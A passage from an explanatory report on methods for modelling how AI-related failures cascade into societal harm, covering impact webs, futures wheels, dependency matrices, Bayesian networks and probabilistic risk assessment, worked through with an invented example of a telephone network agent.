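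| Impacts on | An impact to an exposed item | The disruption of care impacts on patients |
| Mitigates | A protective measure to an impact or a vulnerability | Buying radios mitigates the lack of radios |

Each arrow also has a description, its sources, a level of confidence and, where it applies, a time lag of anywhere from minutes to years. Confidence is low if there is no evidence or only newspaper reports, medium if the evidence includes expert opinion, and high if it includes official data or scientific articles. Many arrows on a map of a new AI use would get medium at best, because they rest on what experts think will happen. Full documentation takes a lot of work. An online collection of 23 Impact Chains for agriculture has 2,668 connections, each with its own description and references.

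This standard would not have settled the argument about satellite phones. "Leads to" means that one item contributes to another, which fits both participants' meanings, so they would still have to say in the description which one they meant.

Pittore and colleagues advise readers to check a map's purpose, place and period before following any arrows. Readers can then work forwards from a hazard or backwards from a harm. They can follow one path to find where an intervention could break it, or examine everything around one impact to find what else could cause it. For example, a hospital manager might start with disrupted care and trace it back to both the storm and the agent. The guidelines also include advice on validating a map with experts and users.

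Impact Chains leave out feedback loops by design. The loop through the engineers' phones would need another kind of diagram.

### Impact Webs and the pandemic in Guayaquil

Sparkes and colleagues developed Impact Webs from an earlier form of Impact Chains, which critics had found too linear. They borrowed feedback loops from causal loop diagrams and added several kinds of item. An Impact Web starts with hazards, threats and shocks, and traces their impacts, which can be good or bad. It also includes interventions, such as a lockdown, and their further impacts. It shows the drivers of risk behind the impacts, such as overcrowded housing, and the root causes of those drivers, such as long-standing political choices. The category "risks that did not manifest" covers expected harms that never happened. The map places items at local, regional or global scale.

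In 2021, the researchers tried the method on the effects of COVID-19 in five places, including a refugee camp in Bangladesh and the city of Guayaquil in Ecuador. For each place, they defined the scope, drafted a first map from documents with COVID-19 as the starting item, and held two workshops with people from communities, government, universities and other organisations. Participants added and corrected items in the first workshop. In the second, they checked the logic and looked for places to intervene. The researchers then checked the result against the literature, merged similar items and wrote a story to go with the map, because the diagram alone can be hard to follow.

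Guayaquil confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 29 February 2020. Years of austerity had left its hospitals short of staff and equipment, and seasonal flooding had already brought more mosquito-borne disease. Health workers without protective gear fell ill and died, which weakened the hospitals further. The health system collapsed, and bodies lay in the streets.

Other paths began with the response. Ecuador closed its borders, which hit Guayaquil hard because the city's economy depends on its port. Many people in informal work lost their income, and families in crowded homes couldn't keep their distance during lockdown. The government responded to the economic damage with more austerity. This and allegations of corruption in emergency health care deepened existing distrust of the state, and widespread protests followed in May. Food shortages were among the risks that did not occur, since the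 city produces food. One good effect was closer cooperation between public bodies and private companies.

A tree that started with the virus and included only failures could easily have left out the border closure, which worked as intended and still caused harm. Similarly, if a telephone company switched off its network agent everywhere after the agent made one bad change, engineers who were out of practice would have to run the whole network by hand.

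Many participants told the researchers that the workshops had helped them understand sectors outside their own. That is some evidence that the process is useful, although the researchers didn't compare it with a simpler meeting. They also acknowledge that different participants would have produced a different map, and that it was hard to know where to stop. The bigger difficulty for new uses of AI is that the Guayaquil group was mapping events that had largely already happened, so its members could use memories and documents to decide whether an arrow belonged on the map.

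### Futures wheels

A futures wheel is meant for changes whose effects nobody has seen yet. Jerome Glenn, a futures researcher, described the method in 1972. Participants write a change in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next. They write the answers around it as first-order consequences, then ask the same question about each one to get second-order consequences, and so on. Three rounds are usually enough. In the last round, participants often ask what new risks and benefits arise for the original change.

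For the telephone company, the change might be that an AI agent takes over the network's settings. The company could then employ fewer engineers at night (a first-order consequence), so fewer people would know how to undo a bad change (second-order) and outages would last longer (third-order). Nothing has to break for this to happen, as with the two masts that the agent switched off.

The wheel is quick to use and requires no training. But in its basic form it is a tree that branches outwards from one change, so it shows neither the storm nor the loop through the engineers' phones unless someone adds them. A consequence in the outer ring also looks as certain as one next to the centre, even though it depends on every step before it.

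### Language models as participants

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether language models could fill in futures wheels. They chose four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that would match people who want to end their lives with assisted-dying providers. Chatbot companions are already widely used, while the app is only an idea.

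Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, worked through three rounds without seeing one another's answers. The researchers assigned each copy an attitude to AI, such as alarmed, curious or enthusiastic, because in a pilot without these attitudes more than 90% of the final consequences were risks. The models then sorted their consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The researchers ran the process thirty times for each use and found few new items after about twenty runs.

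For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in wheels online, and 36 of these 84 people could ask an AI for suggestions. One panel of 170 experts then rated risks generated by the models, and another panel of 120 rated risks suggested by people. Neither panel knew where the risks came from. Among other things, the raters judged whether each risk was systemic, meaning roughly that it could have significant effects across society or international markets.

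| Source of the risks | Distinct risks for each use | Share judged systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 27–47 in an average run | 93% |
| People without AI | 7–20 | 12–43%, and 100% in one case |
| People with AI | 13–32 | 43–63% |

The paper gives the lowest share for people as 12% in its results but 24% in its introduction. The gap between people and models is large either way. Raters also found people's risks less novel, but more likely and more severe.

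The 93% partly measures how well the models followed instructions, because their instructions defined a systemic consequence and asked for one in the third round. A risk can also sound systemic without having a believable cause. One path for the chatbot companion ended in "pervasive disruptions in international digital commerce". Seven specialists the researchers interviewed judged only about 75% of the models' risks to be systemic. One doubted that griefbots could cause social cohesion to collapse. Others set aside risks such as data breaches because they applied to any AI system.

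The specialists also added 19 risks. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy about abuse and the message never reached a school or the police. Others raised a grey market in drugs for assisted dying and electronic waste from discarded toys. The models had produced no environmental risks.

The study doesn't show how models compare with a workshop, because every person worked alone, with nobody to question the arrows they drew. It also provides little evidence about the best current models. In a short trial, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, though not necessarily better ones. The researchers chose the smaller model partly because each run cost about 75 times less.

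Language models seem most useful for collecting events. The specialists said a ready-made list saved them from starting with a blank page, although Fröhling and colleagues warn that AI suggestions can narrow people's thinking. A workshop could reduce that danger by asking participants to list their own events before showing them the models' list. Participants would still have to decide which arrows between events they could defend.

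## Calculating how far a failure spreads

A causal map can show that a telephone outage affects the power supply, but not how much. To calculate how far a failure spreads, analysts have to put numbers on the map's arrows.

### Dependency matrices

A dependency matrix is a table with a row and a column for every sector. Each cell shows how much one sector loses when another fails completely. In the invented matrix below, the energy company uses the telephone network to monitor and control the grid, and the telephone company needs electricity for its masts.

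| | If telecoms fails | If energy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms loses | – | 0.5 |
| Energy loses | 0.4 | – |

A loss of 0 means a sector is working normally, and a loss of 1 means it has stopped. Partial failures do proportionate harm, so a loss of 0.5 in telecoms causes a loss of 0.2 in energy.

Suppose a bad setting from the agent directly reduces telecoms service by 0.2 of its normal level. Energy loses 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 at the first step. Telecoms then loses another 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, which causes energy to lose another 0.016, and so on, with each round a fifth the size of the one before. In total, energy loses 0.10 and telecoms loses 0.25. An analyst who stopped after the first step would underestimate energy's loss by a fifth and miss the additional loss to telecoms.

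One equation covers all the rounds:

q = Aq + c

Here *q* is the list of total losses, *A* is the matrix and *c* is the list of direct losses. Each sector's total loss is whatever the other sectors pass on to it, plus its own direct loss. For the two sectors, this gives:

q(telecoms) = 0.5 × q(energy) + 0.2

q(energy) = 0.4 × q(telecoms)

Putting the second line into the first gives q(telecoms) = 0.2 × q(telecoms) + 0.2, so telecoms loses 0.25 and energy loses 0.10. With more sectors, a computer solves all the equations together:

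q = (I − A)⁻¹c

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the ⁻¹ marks an inverse, the matrix version of dividing. Sellevåg (2021), in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, writes the inverse as the sum I + A + A² + A³ + …, which corresponds to the rounds in the example. *I* gives the direct losses, *A* the losses from the first step, *A*² those from the second, and so on. The sum approaches a fixed total only if losses shrink from each round to the next. They do in the example because 0.4 × 0.5 is less than 1. For a larger matrix, the largest eigenvalue, which measures how much losses grow or shrink per round in the long run, must be below 1.

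Researchers call this the inoperability input-output model, where "inoperability" is the share of a sector's normal output that it fails to deliver. It adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's model of how industries depend on one another's products. *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (Haimes and Jiang, 2001) applied Leontief's equations to infrastructure. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors* (Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2005) set out the theory more fully and pointed out that the American government already publishes economic statistics that can support the model.

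The values in *q* give only the size of each loss. The matrix starts from a failure that has happened, so the telephone company would still need something like its event tree to estimate how likely that failure is.

### Where the numbers come from

Sellevåg, who studied the model for Norway's defence research institute, describes three ways to fill in a matrix.

Analysts can fill in each cell by tracing the physical connections between systems. The cell gets a 1 if a failure in one system is certain to stop the other, and 0.5 if it halves the other's performance. Where the effect varies, analysts have to work through every scenario and average the results, which takes enormous effort for all but the simplest systems.

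Analysts can also use national accounts, assuming that sectors depend on each other physically as much as they do economically. The data is thorough, but the assumption is doubtful. A hospital spends a tiny part of its budget on phones, which is a poor guide to how well it would cope without them. Large disruptions can also change the structure of the economy, so analysts using this data often limit direct losses to 10%, which is too low for a proper study of a nationwide outage.

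The third way is to ask experts. Sellevåg uses a scale developed by Roberto Setola and colleagues, which runs from 0 for no effect, through 0.05 for a significant loss of service in one region, to 0.5 for a complete stop. Each operator rates how other sectors' failures would affect its own service, because operators often find it hard to say what their own failure would do to others. The hospital manager, not the telephone company, should therefore fill in the hospital's row. The scale's numbers are partly a convention. A complete stop counts as 0.5 here but as 1 in the physical method, so the same judgement can produce cascades of different sizes.

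A dynamic version of the model adds time:

q(t + 1) = q(t) + K[Aq(t) + c(t) − q(t)]

The part in brackets is the gap between the loss a sector is heading for and the loss it has now. *K* contains one number for each sector, which sets how much of that gap the sector closes in each period. Sellevåg ran this version on a fictitious country with 13 sectors. An outage in one sector lasted twelve hours, but the sectors affected indirectly were at their worst 40 to 80 hours after the outage began. A hospital might therefore stand down its emergency staff too early if it did so as soon as the phones came back.

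Analysts who want to know how far a failure spreads should leave out losses in the sector where it started, because these can make up most of the total. In one of Sellevåg's results, a disruption of banking caused slightly more total loss over the twelve hours than a disruption of electricity, even though other sectors depend more on electricity. Sellevåg took this as evidence that indirect effects matter, but almost all of the total for banking is banking's own loss. On a measure that adds up losses over time, the losses in the other twelve sectors come to about 0.01 for the banking disruption and 0.05 for the electricity disruption.

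### When half a failure does less than half the harm

In the linear model, a failure half as large does half as much damage. Real systems have batteries, spare pumps and second suppliers, which can absorb a small failure but not a large one. *Dynamic inoperability input-output modeling of a system of systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) tests how much this matters by simulating failures in a power grid and a water network, component by component. It then compares a fixed coefficient with one that changes with the size of the power failure.

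| Loss of power | Loss of water, fixed coefficient | Loss of water, changing coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The fixed coefficient overstated the medium failure by a factor of about two and a half. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because Clavijo Mesa and colleagues took the coefficient from severe failures. A coefficient taken from medium failures would have been closer for those but too low for the severe case, so no single number can fit both.

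Their simulation also showed that the failure of a single water treatment facility could stop the entire water network. Giving the facility a backup generator cut the initial loss of water in the severe case from about 0.75 to 0.45. A matrix of whole sectors would hide the facility's importance, because the facility is just part of the cell for water.

A linear model can also produce a loss greater than an infrastructure's entire output, which is impossible. In an example from Clavijo Mesa and colleagues, two infrastructures have coefficients of 0.6 and 0.3, and a direct loss of 0.8 to one of them becomes a total loss of 0.98. With the same coefficients, a direct loss of 0.9 would become a total loss of 1.10, or 110% of output.

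The model also adds up the effects of simultaneous failures without accounting for how they might make each other worse. Suppose the energy company uses the same AI agent as the telephone company, and a faulty update causes a direct loss of 0.2 at each. In the two-sector matrix, telecoms then loses 0.375 and energy 0.35, the sums of what each would lose if the two failures happened separately. In practice, the losses could be larger, because the two companies might need the same repair crews, or each might have planned to rely on the other in an emergency.

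### Eleven sectors and 308,152 loops

Experts usually estimate only the direct effects of a failure. In June 2014, Norway's civil protection agency brought 30 experts from seven sectors to a one-day seminar on a hypothetical cyberattack that shuts down the country's telecoms network for five days. The participants described what would happen in their own sectors, and the organisers rated the impact as high for finance, security services, railways and airlines, moderate for health, and low for water and energy. The agency's report describes one feedback loop, in which even minor disruptions to energy would make the telecoms failure much worse, but it contains no ratings of indirect effects.

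In *Reliability of expert estimates of cascading failures in Critical Infrastructure*, Abdelgawad and Gonzalez (2019) examined how much such exercises leave out. The Norwegian ratings covered the failure of only one sector, so the two researchers used Ana Laugé's survey of infrastructure managers in Spain. The managers had rated, from 0 to 5, how badly a failure in each of 11 sectors would directly affect each of the others, for outages of six different lengths. Laugé averaged their answers into six dependency matrices. For outages of more than 24 hours, for example, the average rating was 4.0 for the impact of a telecoms failure on health care, but only 1.6 for the impact of a health care failure on telecoms.

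Abdelgawad and Gonzalez put these ratings into a simulation. Every sector starts with all its operations running. A failure in another sector shuts some of them down, at a rate that depends on Laugé's ratings, and repairs gradually restore them. Because nearly every one of the 11 sectors affects nearly every other, there are many possible routes through them, and the model contains 308,152 feedback loops. Most of these loops may carry very little damage.

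They ran the simulation twice for each length of telecoms outage. In the first run, only the telecoms failure could affect other sectors. In the second, those sectors could also pass on their own losses. For each sector, they added up the capacity lost over time and calculated how much greater the loss was in the second run.

| Length of telecoms outage | Extra loss from the full cascade, across ten sectors |
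|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0% |
| 6 hours | 0% |
| 12 hours | 4–10% |
| 24 hours | 8–19% |
| 1 week | 16–44% |
| 2 weeks | 14–41% |

For health care, the full cascade added 11% at 24 hours and 31% at one week. Food supply had the largest increase at 24 hours, and civil administration had the largest at one week. Growth had largely stopped by two weeks, and the percentage fell slightly in several sectors.

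These figures compare two runs of one model, so they show how much the indirect links add if Laugé's ratings and the rest of the model are right. Nobody compared a forecast with an observed outage, so the figures don't show how reliable the experts were, despite the paper's title.

Several of the model's settings were assumptions.

- A sector serves the others fully until less than 95% of its capacity is running. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez chose this figure arbitrarily.
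- Repairs take 72 hours on average in every sector, whether the sector is a bank or a power grid.
- The telecoms failure has a magnitude of 10, the highest on the model's scale.

The 95% threshold probably explains the zeros. A sector that loses less than 5% of its capacity passes no losses on to other sectors, and in a short outage the other sectors presumably stay above 95%. The higher the threshold, the sooner the cascade would start. The model therefore gives little reason to think that a six-hour outage is safe.

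The survey answers might also include some of the indirect effects. Laugé asked about direct dependencies, but a manager imagining a week without telephones may find it hard to ignore the power cuts that would follow. If so, the simulation would count some of the damage twice. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez point out that the answers must also implicitly account for any emergency measures the managers expected to take.

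They varied the parameters and found the same general pattern, in which the full cascade adds more as the outage gets longer. They expect this pattern to hold in other countries but don't claim that the percentages would. That seems right, and the pattern is useful even without exact numbers. A group that considers only direct effects will probably rate a short telephone outage reasonably well but underestimate a long one.

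### Common causes and Bayesian networks

In a cascade, one failure leads to another. But two systems can also fail together because of a common cause, a single fault that affects both. An analyst can enter a common cause in a dependency matrix by giving several sectors a direct loss, as with the faulty update at the two companies. But the matrix can't show how likely the sectors are to fail together.

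A Bayesian network can be used to calculate how far a failure spreads. It is a diagram of nodes joined by arrows, in which each node represents something that may be true or false, or may take one of several values. A node's parents are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability that the nodes take a particular set of values, much like multiplying along a branch of an event tree.

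In the telephone example, suppose both checks look up equipment in the same inventory. If the inventory is out of date, both may approve a setting they should have stopped. The network has an arrow from this shared flaw to each check.

| | Flaw present | Flaw absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The first check misses a harmful change | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| The second check misses a harmful change | 0.42 | 0.02 |

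Each check still misses one harmful change in ten, as before:

0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.1

But the probability that both miss the same change is no longer 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01:

0.2 × 0.42² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0356

The yearly probability that the agent disrupts hospital care is now 0.3 × 0.0356 × 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.0011, instead of 0.0003. That is about once in 940 years instead of once in 3,300. A company that tested each check separately would find the same miss rate of 0.1 in both cases. To tell them apart, it would have to test both checks on the same harmful changes and count how often both miss.

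The flaw also makes additional checks less useful. A third check that independently missed one change in ten would cut the probability that all the checks miss a change from 0.0356 to 0.00356. If it used the same inventory and had the same miss rates as the other two, the probability would fall only to about 0.015. Correcting the inventory would help far more than adding either check, because the two existing checks would then both miss a change with a probability of only 0.02² = 0.0004.

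Analysts update a Bayesian network with Bayes' theorem, after which it is named. Suppose an engineer discovers that the first check has missed a harmful change. The probability that the flaw is present rises from 0.2 to:

0.2 × 0.42 / 0.1 = 0.84

The probability that the second check will miss the same change also rises, from 0.1 to 0.356. No arrow joins the two checks, but a miss by one is evidence about the flaw, which also affects the other. One observed miss would therefore be a good reason to stop using the agent until someone has examined the inventory. In an event tree with a fixed 0.1 probability of a miss for each check, the first miss would not change the probability of the second.

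The 0.84 depends heavily on the numbers in the table. If the checks missed 0.42 of harmful changes with the flaw and 0.05 without it, one miss would raise the probability of the flaw to only 0.68. The company might have some idea how often its inventories are wrong, but it would probably have to add errors to a copy of the inventory to learn how often they make the checks fail.

The tables also specify whether an arrow means "makes more likely" or "is required for". If a parent is required, the table has a 0 in every row where that parent is false. An AND gate in a fault tree is a table with a 1 in the row where all the parents are true and a 0 in every other row.

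The drawback is the size of the tables. A node with *n* yes-or-no parents needs a probability for each of 2ⁿ combinations, so a node with three parents needs 8 probabilities and one with ten needs 1,024. No expert can give 1,024 careful answers about one event, and many of the combinations will be ones nobody has seen. Analysts can reduce the number by grouping parents or assuming that they act separately, but then the experts no longer judge every combination.

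A Bayesian network also can't contain feedback loops, such as the one in which an outage cuts off the engineers and slows its own repair. The calculation starts with nodes that have no parents and works forwards, but in a loop every node has a parent, so there is nowhere to start. An analyst can get around this by using a separate set of nodes for each hour, so that the outage at noon affects contact with the engineers at noon, which affects the outage at one o'clock. This is called a dynamic Bayesian network. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues consider the experts' settings for such networks highly subjective, and note that the amount of computation makes them hard to use for large systems. Jackson and colleagues, who also discuss a Bayesian network built to set thresholds for AI risk, warn that adding time in this way greatly increases the number of values to estimate.

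### What each method needs from experts

| Method | What experts have to supply | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency matrix | One number for each direction between each pair of sectors, or 110 numbers for 11 sectors | How likely the failure is, and in the basic version any threshold, backup or change over time |
| Bayesian network | A probability for every combination of each node's parents | Feedback loops, unless the analyst repeats the nodes over time |
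| Simulation | Rules for how each part reacts, with thresholds, repair times and starting conditions | Any behaviour that the rules don't include, and likelihoods unless the analyst varies the inputs over many runs |

Matrices are the easiest for experts to fill in. A hospital manager can estimate what the hospital would lose in a day without phones, and the calculation then works out the indirect effects. Bayesian networks are harder because experts must estimate how likely one event is under each combination of several others, which people rarely think about. Simulations often need numbers that nobody has. Abdelgawad and Gonzalez had survey data for the links between sectors but had to assume the threshold, and simulations that follow individual components need far more data.

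The telephone company could use all three methods for different questions. A Bayesian network would suit the path from the agent to the outage, where the main worry is that the checks fail together. A matrix could show which other sectors are at risk once the phones are down. A simulation would be worth the effort only where time and feedback matter most, as with the repair crews who depend on the phones. None of the three would reveal a link that the experts overlooked.

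All three also get harder to fill in as the analyst adds detail, partly because of the correlations. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that the parameters are independent, which sets all of these correlations to zero. Touzet and colleagues make a similar complaint about published estimates of AI risk. The independence assumption is often wrong. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection, so several steps of an attack become more likely together.

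Even a modest correlation can matter. The two checks with the shared flaw have a correlation of about 0.28 (0 means they fail independently, and 1 means they always fail together), which makes a double miss more than three times as likely. But estimating 45 correlations without data could make a model worse. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in new parameters may defeat the purpose of adding them, and they see this as a reason to use fewer.

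When the company doesn't know how strongly its two checks are related, it can still calculate the risk for two cases. If the checks fail independently, the agent disrupts hospital care with a probability of 0.0003 a year. If they always fail together, the second check adds nothing and the probability is 0.003. The true probability is between these two figures, or below 0.0003 if the checks tend to catch each other's mistakes. If 0.003 is acceptable, the company doesn't need to estimate the correlation. If only 0.0003 is acceptable, it should find out what the checks have in common before it relies on them.

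## Tracing paths from an AI system to harm in society

Dependency matrices and Bayesian networks calculate the consequences of a failure once someone has identified it. The developer of a general-purpose AI model must first work out which failures are possible, because customers may use the model in thousands of ways that each fail differently. Two groups of researchers have built methods that trace paths from the properties of an AI system to harm in society. One method covers as many kinds of harm as possible and gives rough answers, while the other covers a few scenarios in detail and gives a figure in dollars.

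### Legal demands for risk modelling

Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign the Code to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code's glossary defines that phrase in general terms, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, although Jackson and colleagues describe it as undefined. The Code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Developers have to choose a method for each risk and defend their choice.

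California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most advanced AI models will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. If an agent accidentally issued a bad network setting and the resulting outage killed 60 hospital patients, the incident would meet the numerical threshold but probably wouldn't count as any of the listed kinds.

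Neither the Code nor the California law gives a formula for getting from a model's test results to a number of deaths.

### Hazards listed by aspect

Probabilistic risk assessment is the nuclear industry's name for the kind of analysis that the Reactor Safety Study pioneered, in which engineers break a plant into parts and combine the parts' failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can yet break a neural network into parts in this way. They divide up the properties of the AI system and its surroundings instead, and call these properties aspects. There are four categories:

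- Capabilities are what the system can do. The telephone company's agent can plan a series of changes.
- Domain knowledge is what the system knows about fields where mistakes or misuse are dangerous, such as critical infrastructure.
- Affordances are the access and tools that people give it, such as permission to change settings.
- Impact domains are the parts of the world that could suffer, from a person's health to a whole ecosystem.

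The list has about sixty aspects in ten groups. Assessors write down hazards for each entry and add any that are specific to the system they are assessing.

For each aspect, assessors suppose that it reaches the highest plausible level for this system while everything else stays the same, and ask what new harms become possible. For example, the telephone company could imagine that its agent's skill and knowledge stay fixed but its access extends from one region to the whole country. A bad setting that used to cut off one district could then cut off every hospital at once, so the company might decide to limit the agent's access even if the agent seems reliable. Assessors can also look at pairs of aspects, since harmless knowledge may become dangerous when combined with a new tool.

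Wisakanto and colleagues also consider two kinds of hazard for each aspect. A system can fail at something people want it to do, or succeed at something they don't want. They think the second kind will cause the larger harms and is harder to predict, because a test for errors won't find it. The two can also combine, as when the agent that was good at saving power switched off both masts because it failed to notice that its status record was out of date.

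This covers so much ground that no path gets the attention a specialist would give it. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this and say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

### From a biased diagnosis to public health

Assessors next connect the aspects to harms. They can work forwards from a capability, often with an event tree, or backwards from a harm, often with a fault tree. They write down the intermediate steps and how the risk passes from each step to the next. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 ways this can happen, which they call propagation operators. One of their example paths starts with an AI system that classifies patients' conditions.

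1. The system is less accurate for one group of patients than for others (the operator is "skew").
2. Each wrong diagnosis does a small amount of harm, and the harms add up as more doctors use the system ("accrual").
3. Other healthcare providers adopt similar models, so the same patients are at a disadvantage wherever they go ("correlation").
4. Medical practices adapt to the systems and come to rely on them ("entrainment").
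5. The health of vulnerable populations gets worse.

No single wrong diagnosis on this path would alarm anyone. A hospital that tested only its own copy of the system could also miss the third step, which depends on what other hospitals buy. An assessor who worked backwards from poor health in one group might find other causes, such as patients who stop going to the doctor because they no longer trust the diagnosis.

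The operators work well as prompts, but they don't measure anything. Calling the fourth step "entrainment" doesn't indicate how likely it is or how long it takes, and the example contains no data. The definitions are also loose, so two assessors could easily give the same step different labels. In the list of operators, "accrual" means that an event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over a longer period, and "accumulation" means that small harms add up. The example, however, uses "accrual" for small harms that add up.

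Operators can also change each other's effects, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each of 100 hospitals has a 1 in 1,000 chance every month of a serious run of wrong diagnoses. If the hospitals fail independently, the probability that at least one of them has such a run within a year is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If they all use the same model and always fail together, there are only twelve chances a year for it to happen:

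1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 0.012

Both cases have an expected 1.2 failures a year, but the first is a common local problem and the second is a rare event that hits all 100 hospitals in the same month. An assessor who added up the risk hospital by hospital would miss this difference.

### Bands and the report card

Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose one of nine likelihood bands, most of which cover a factor of ten, rather than give an exact probability. Assessors also choose one of six levels of severity. To choose the likelihood band, they break the path into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and record the evidence for every estimate. For example, if testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of attempts, an assessor could use that as partial evidence for one step, after considering how closely the test resembled the scenario.

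| Severity | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal | 1 | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

Severity can also depend on lost jobs, environmental damage, social disorder and international conflict. A lookup table then assigns each pair of bands a risk level from 0 to 9.

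Suppose that the disruption of hospital care in the telephone example would kill at least 20 people, which is severity 2. When the two checks failed independently, the path had a probability of 0.0003 a year. That is in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so the risk level is 3. With the outdated inventory that both checks relied on, the probability was about 0.0011, which is just inside the next band and raises the risk level to 4. If the probability had risen only to 0.0009, the level would have stayed at 3 even though the risk had tripled. The bands are deliberately this coarse because nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented event to within a factor of three.

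They are less suitable for checking a legal limit. Severity 2 covers 20 to 699 deaths, and $200 million to just under $7 billion in damage. California's limits of 50 people and $1 billion both fall within those ranges, so a severity 2 rating does not show whether the scenario is serious enough to fall under the law.

The tables also contain some apparent mistakes. Severity 5 requires only 15,000 people to lose their jobs for a year, while severity 4 requires 12 million. Probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion have no band. The method comes as a spreadsheet, an early version of which was in its first user tests when the paper appeared.

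The spreadsheet produces a report card with a risk level for each group of aspects and an overall level. Each is the highest level of any scenario it covers, so averaging can't hide a serious risk. But the report card doesn't show how the probabilities of separate scenarios add up. If the telephone company found ten independent paths to severity 2, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000 a year, each would have risk level 3. The probability that at least one occurs is about 1 in 200, which would be level 4, but the report card would still show 3. A reader would have to notice the problem in a separate table that counts the scenarios in each pair of bands.

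In other ways the method tends to produce high estimates. When assessors on a team disagree, they compare their reasons and revise their estimates, and the team keeps the highest one that remains. A bigger team is more likely to produce a high estimate, and a longer assessment is more likely to find a bad scenario. A developer that assessed its model thoroughly could therefore get a worse report card than a competitor that was less careful. Results are comparable only between assessments of similar depth, and the report card has to include a code for the depth of the assessment and whether a team or one person did it.

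Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessment methods and rate probabilistic risk assessment high on coverage of threats to society but low on enforcing objectivity. They accept that another team may not reproduce exactly the same levels. Experts from high-risk industries who reviewed the method liked that it breaks scenarios into steps and makes assessors document their uncertainty, but their approval isn't evidence that the levels are right. The written record may be more valuable than the levels, because critics can find and dispute the step they disagree with.

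### A six-step calculation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, consider the choice of scenarios in the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues potentially overwhelming. Their own method takes a small number of scenarios and tries to put a figure on each. For deliberate misuse, the figure comes from four factors:

annual harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

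The method has six steps.

1. The analysts choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combined lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gave 560 combinations. They kept a few that were plausible, had often happened before, or seemed likely to change most with AI.
2. They break each scenario into parts that an expert can estimate.
3. They estimate a baseline, which is the risk if nobody used AI, from historical records and case studies.
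4. They choose risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that serve as indirect evidence. In practice these are benchmarks, meaning standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. The analysts rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. They ask experts how each part of the scenario would change if attackers had an AI model that could reliably do every task up to a given difficulty. Experts answer for about five difficulties, using a structured procedure called the IDEA protocol, and the analysts fill in the values between them.
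6. They turn the answers into probability distributions and run a simulation to combine them.

The second step splits the estimate into small parts, which are easier to think about and to match to a benchmark. But an expert who estimates the chance of success as a whole can allow for routes nobody has listed, and analysts lose this allowance when they split the estimate into listed routes. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for the same part, so that the combined answer doesn't describe any one believable attack.

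The baseline in the third step matters because harm also happens without AI. Suppose that before the telephone company had an agent, the probability that its engineers issued a harmful change was 0.1 a year, and the other numbers were the same. The risk to hospital care was then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0001 a year. With the agent it is 0.0003, so AI adds 0.0002. Loss of control has no comparable baseline because it can't happen without AI.

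The sixth step turns each expert's answer into a curve. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the cost of an attack, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here *m* is the most likely value, and *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values. If an outage would most likely last 6 hours but could last anywhere from 2 to 34, the average is (2 + 24 + 34) / 6 = 10 hours. An analyst who used only the 6-hour estimate would underestimate the average by 40%. Experts give a plausible range and say how confident they are that the true value is inside it, rather than supplying *a* and *b* directly. A computer then finds the curve that fits best.

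The simulation then draws one value from each curve, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. In each round, all the values come from the same expert, because people who worry about one step often worry about the next. Suppose an optimist gives two steps a probability of 0.1 each and a pessimist gives them 0.5 each. Averaging the probabilities for each step and then multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each expert's probabilities first gives 0.01 for the optimist and 0.25 for the pessimist, with an average of 0.13.

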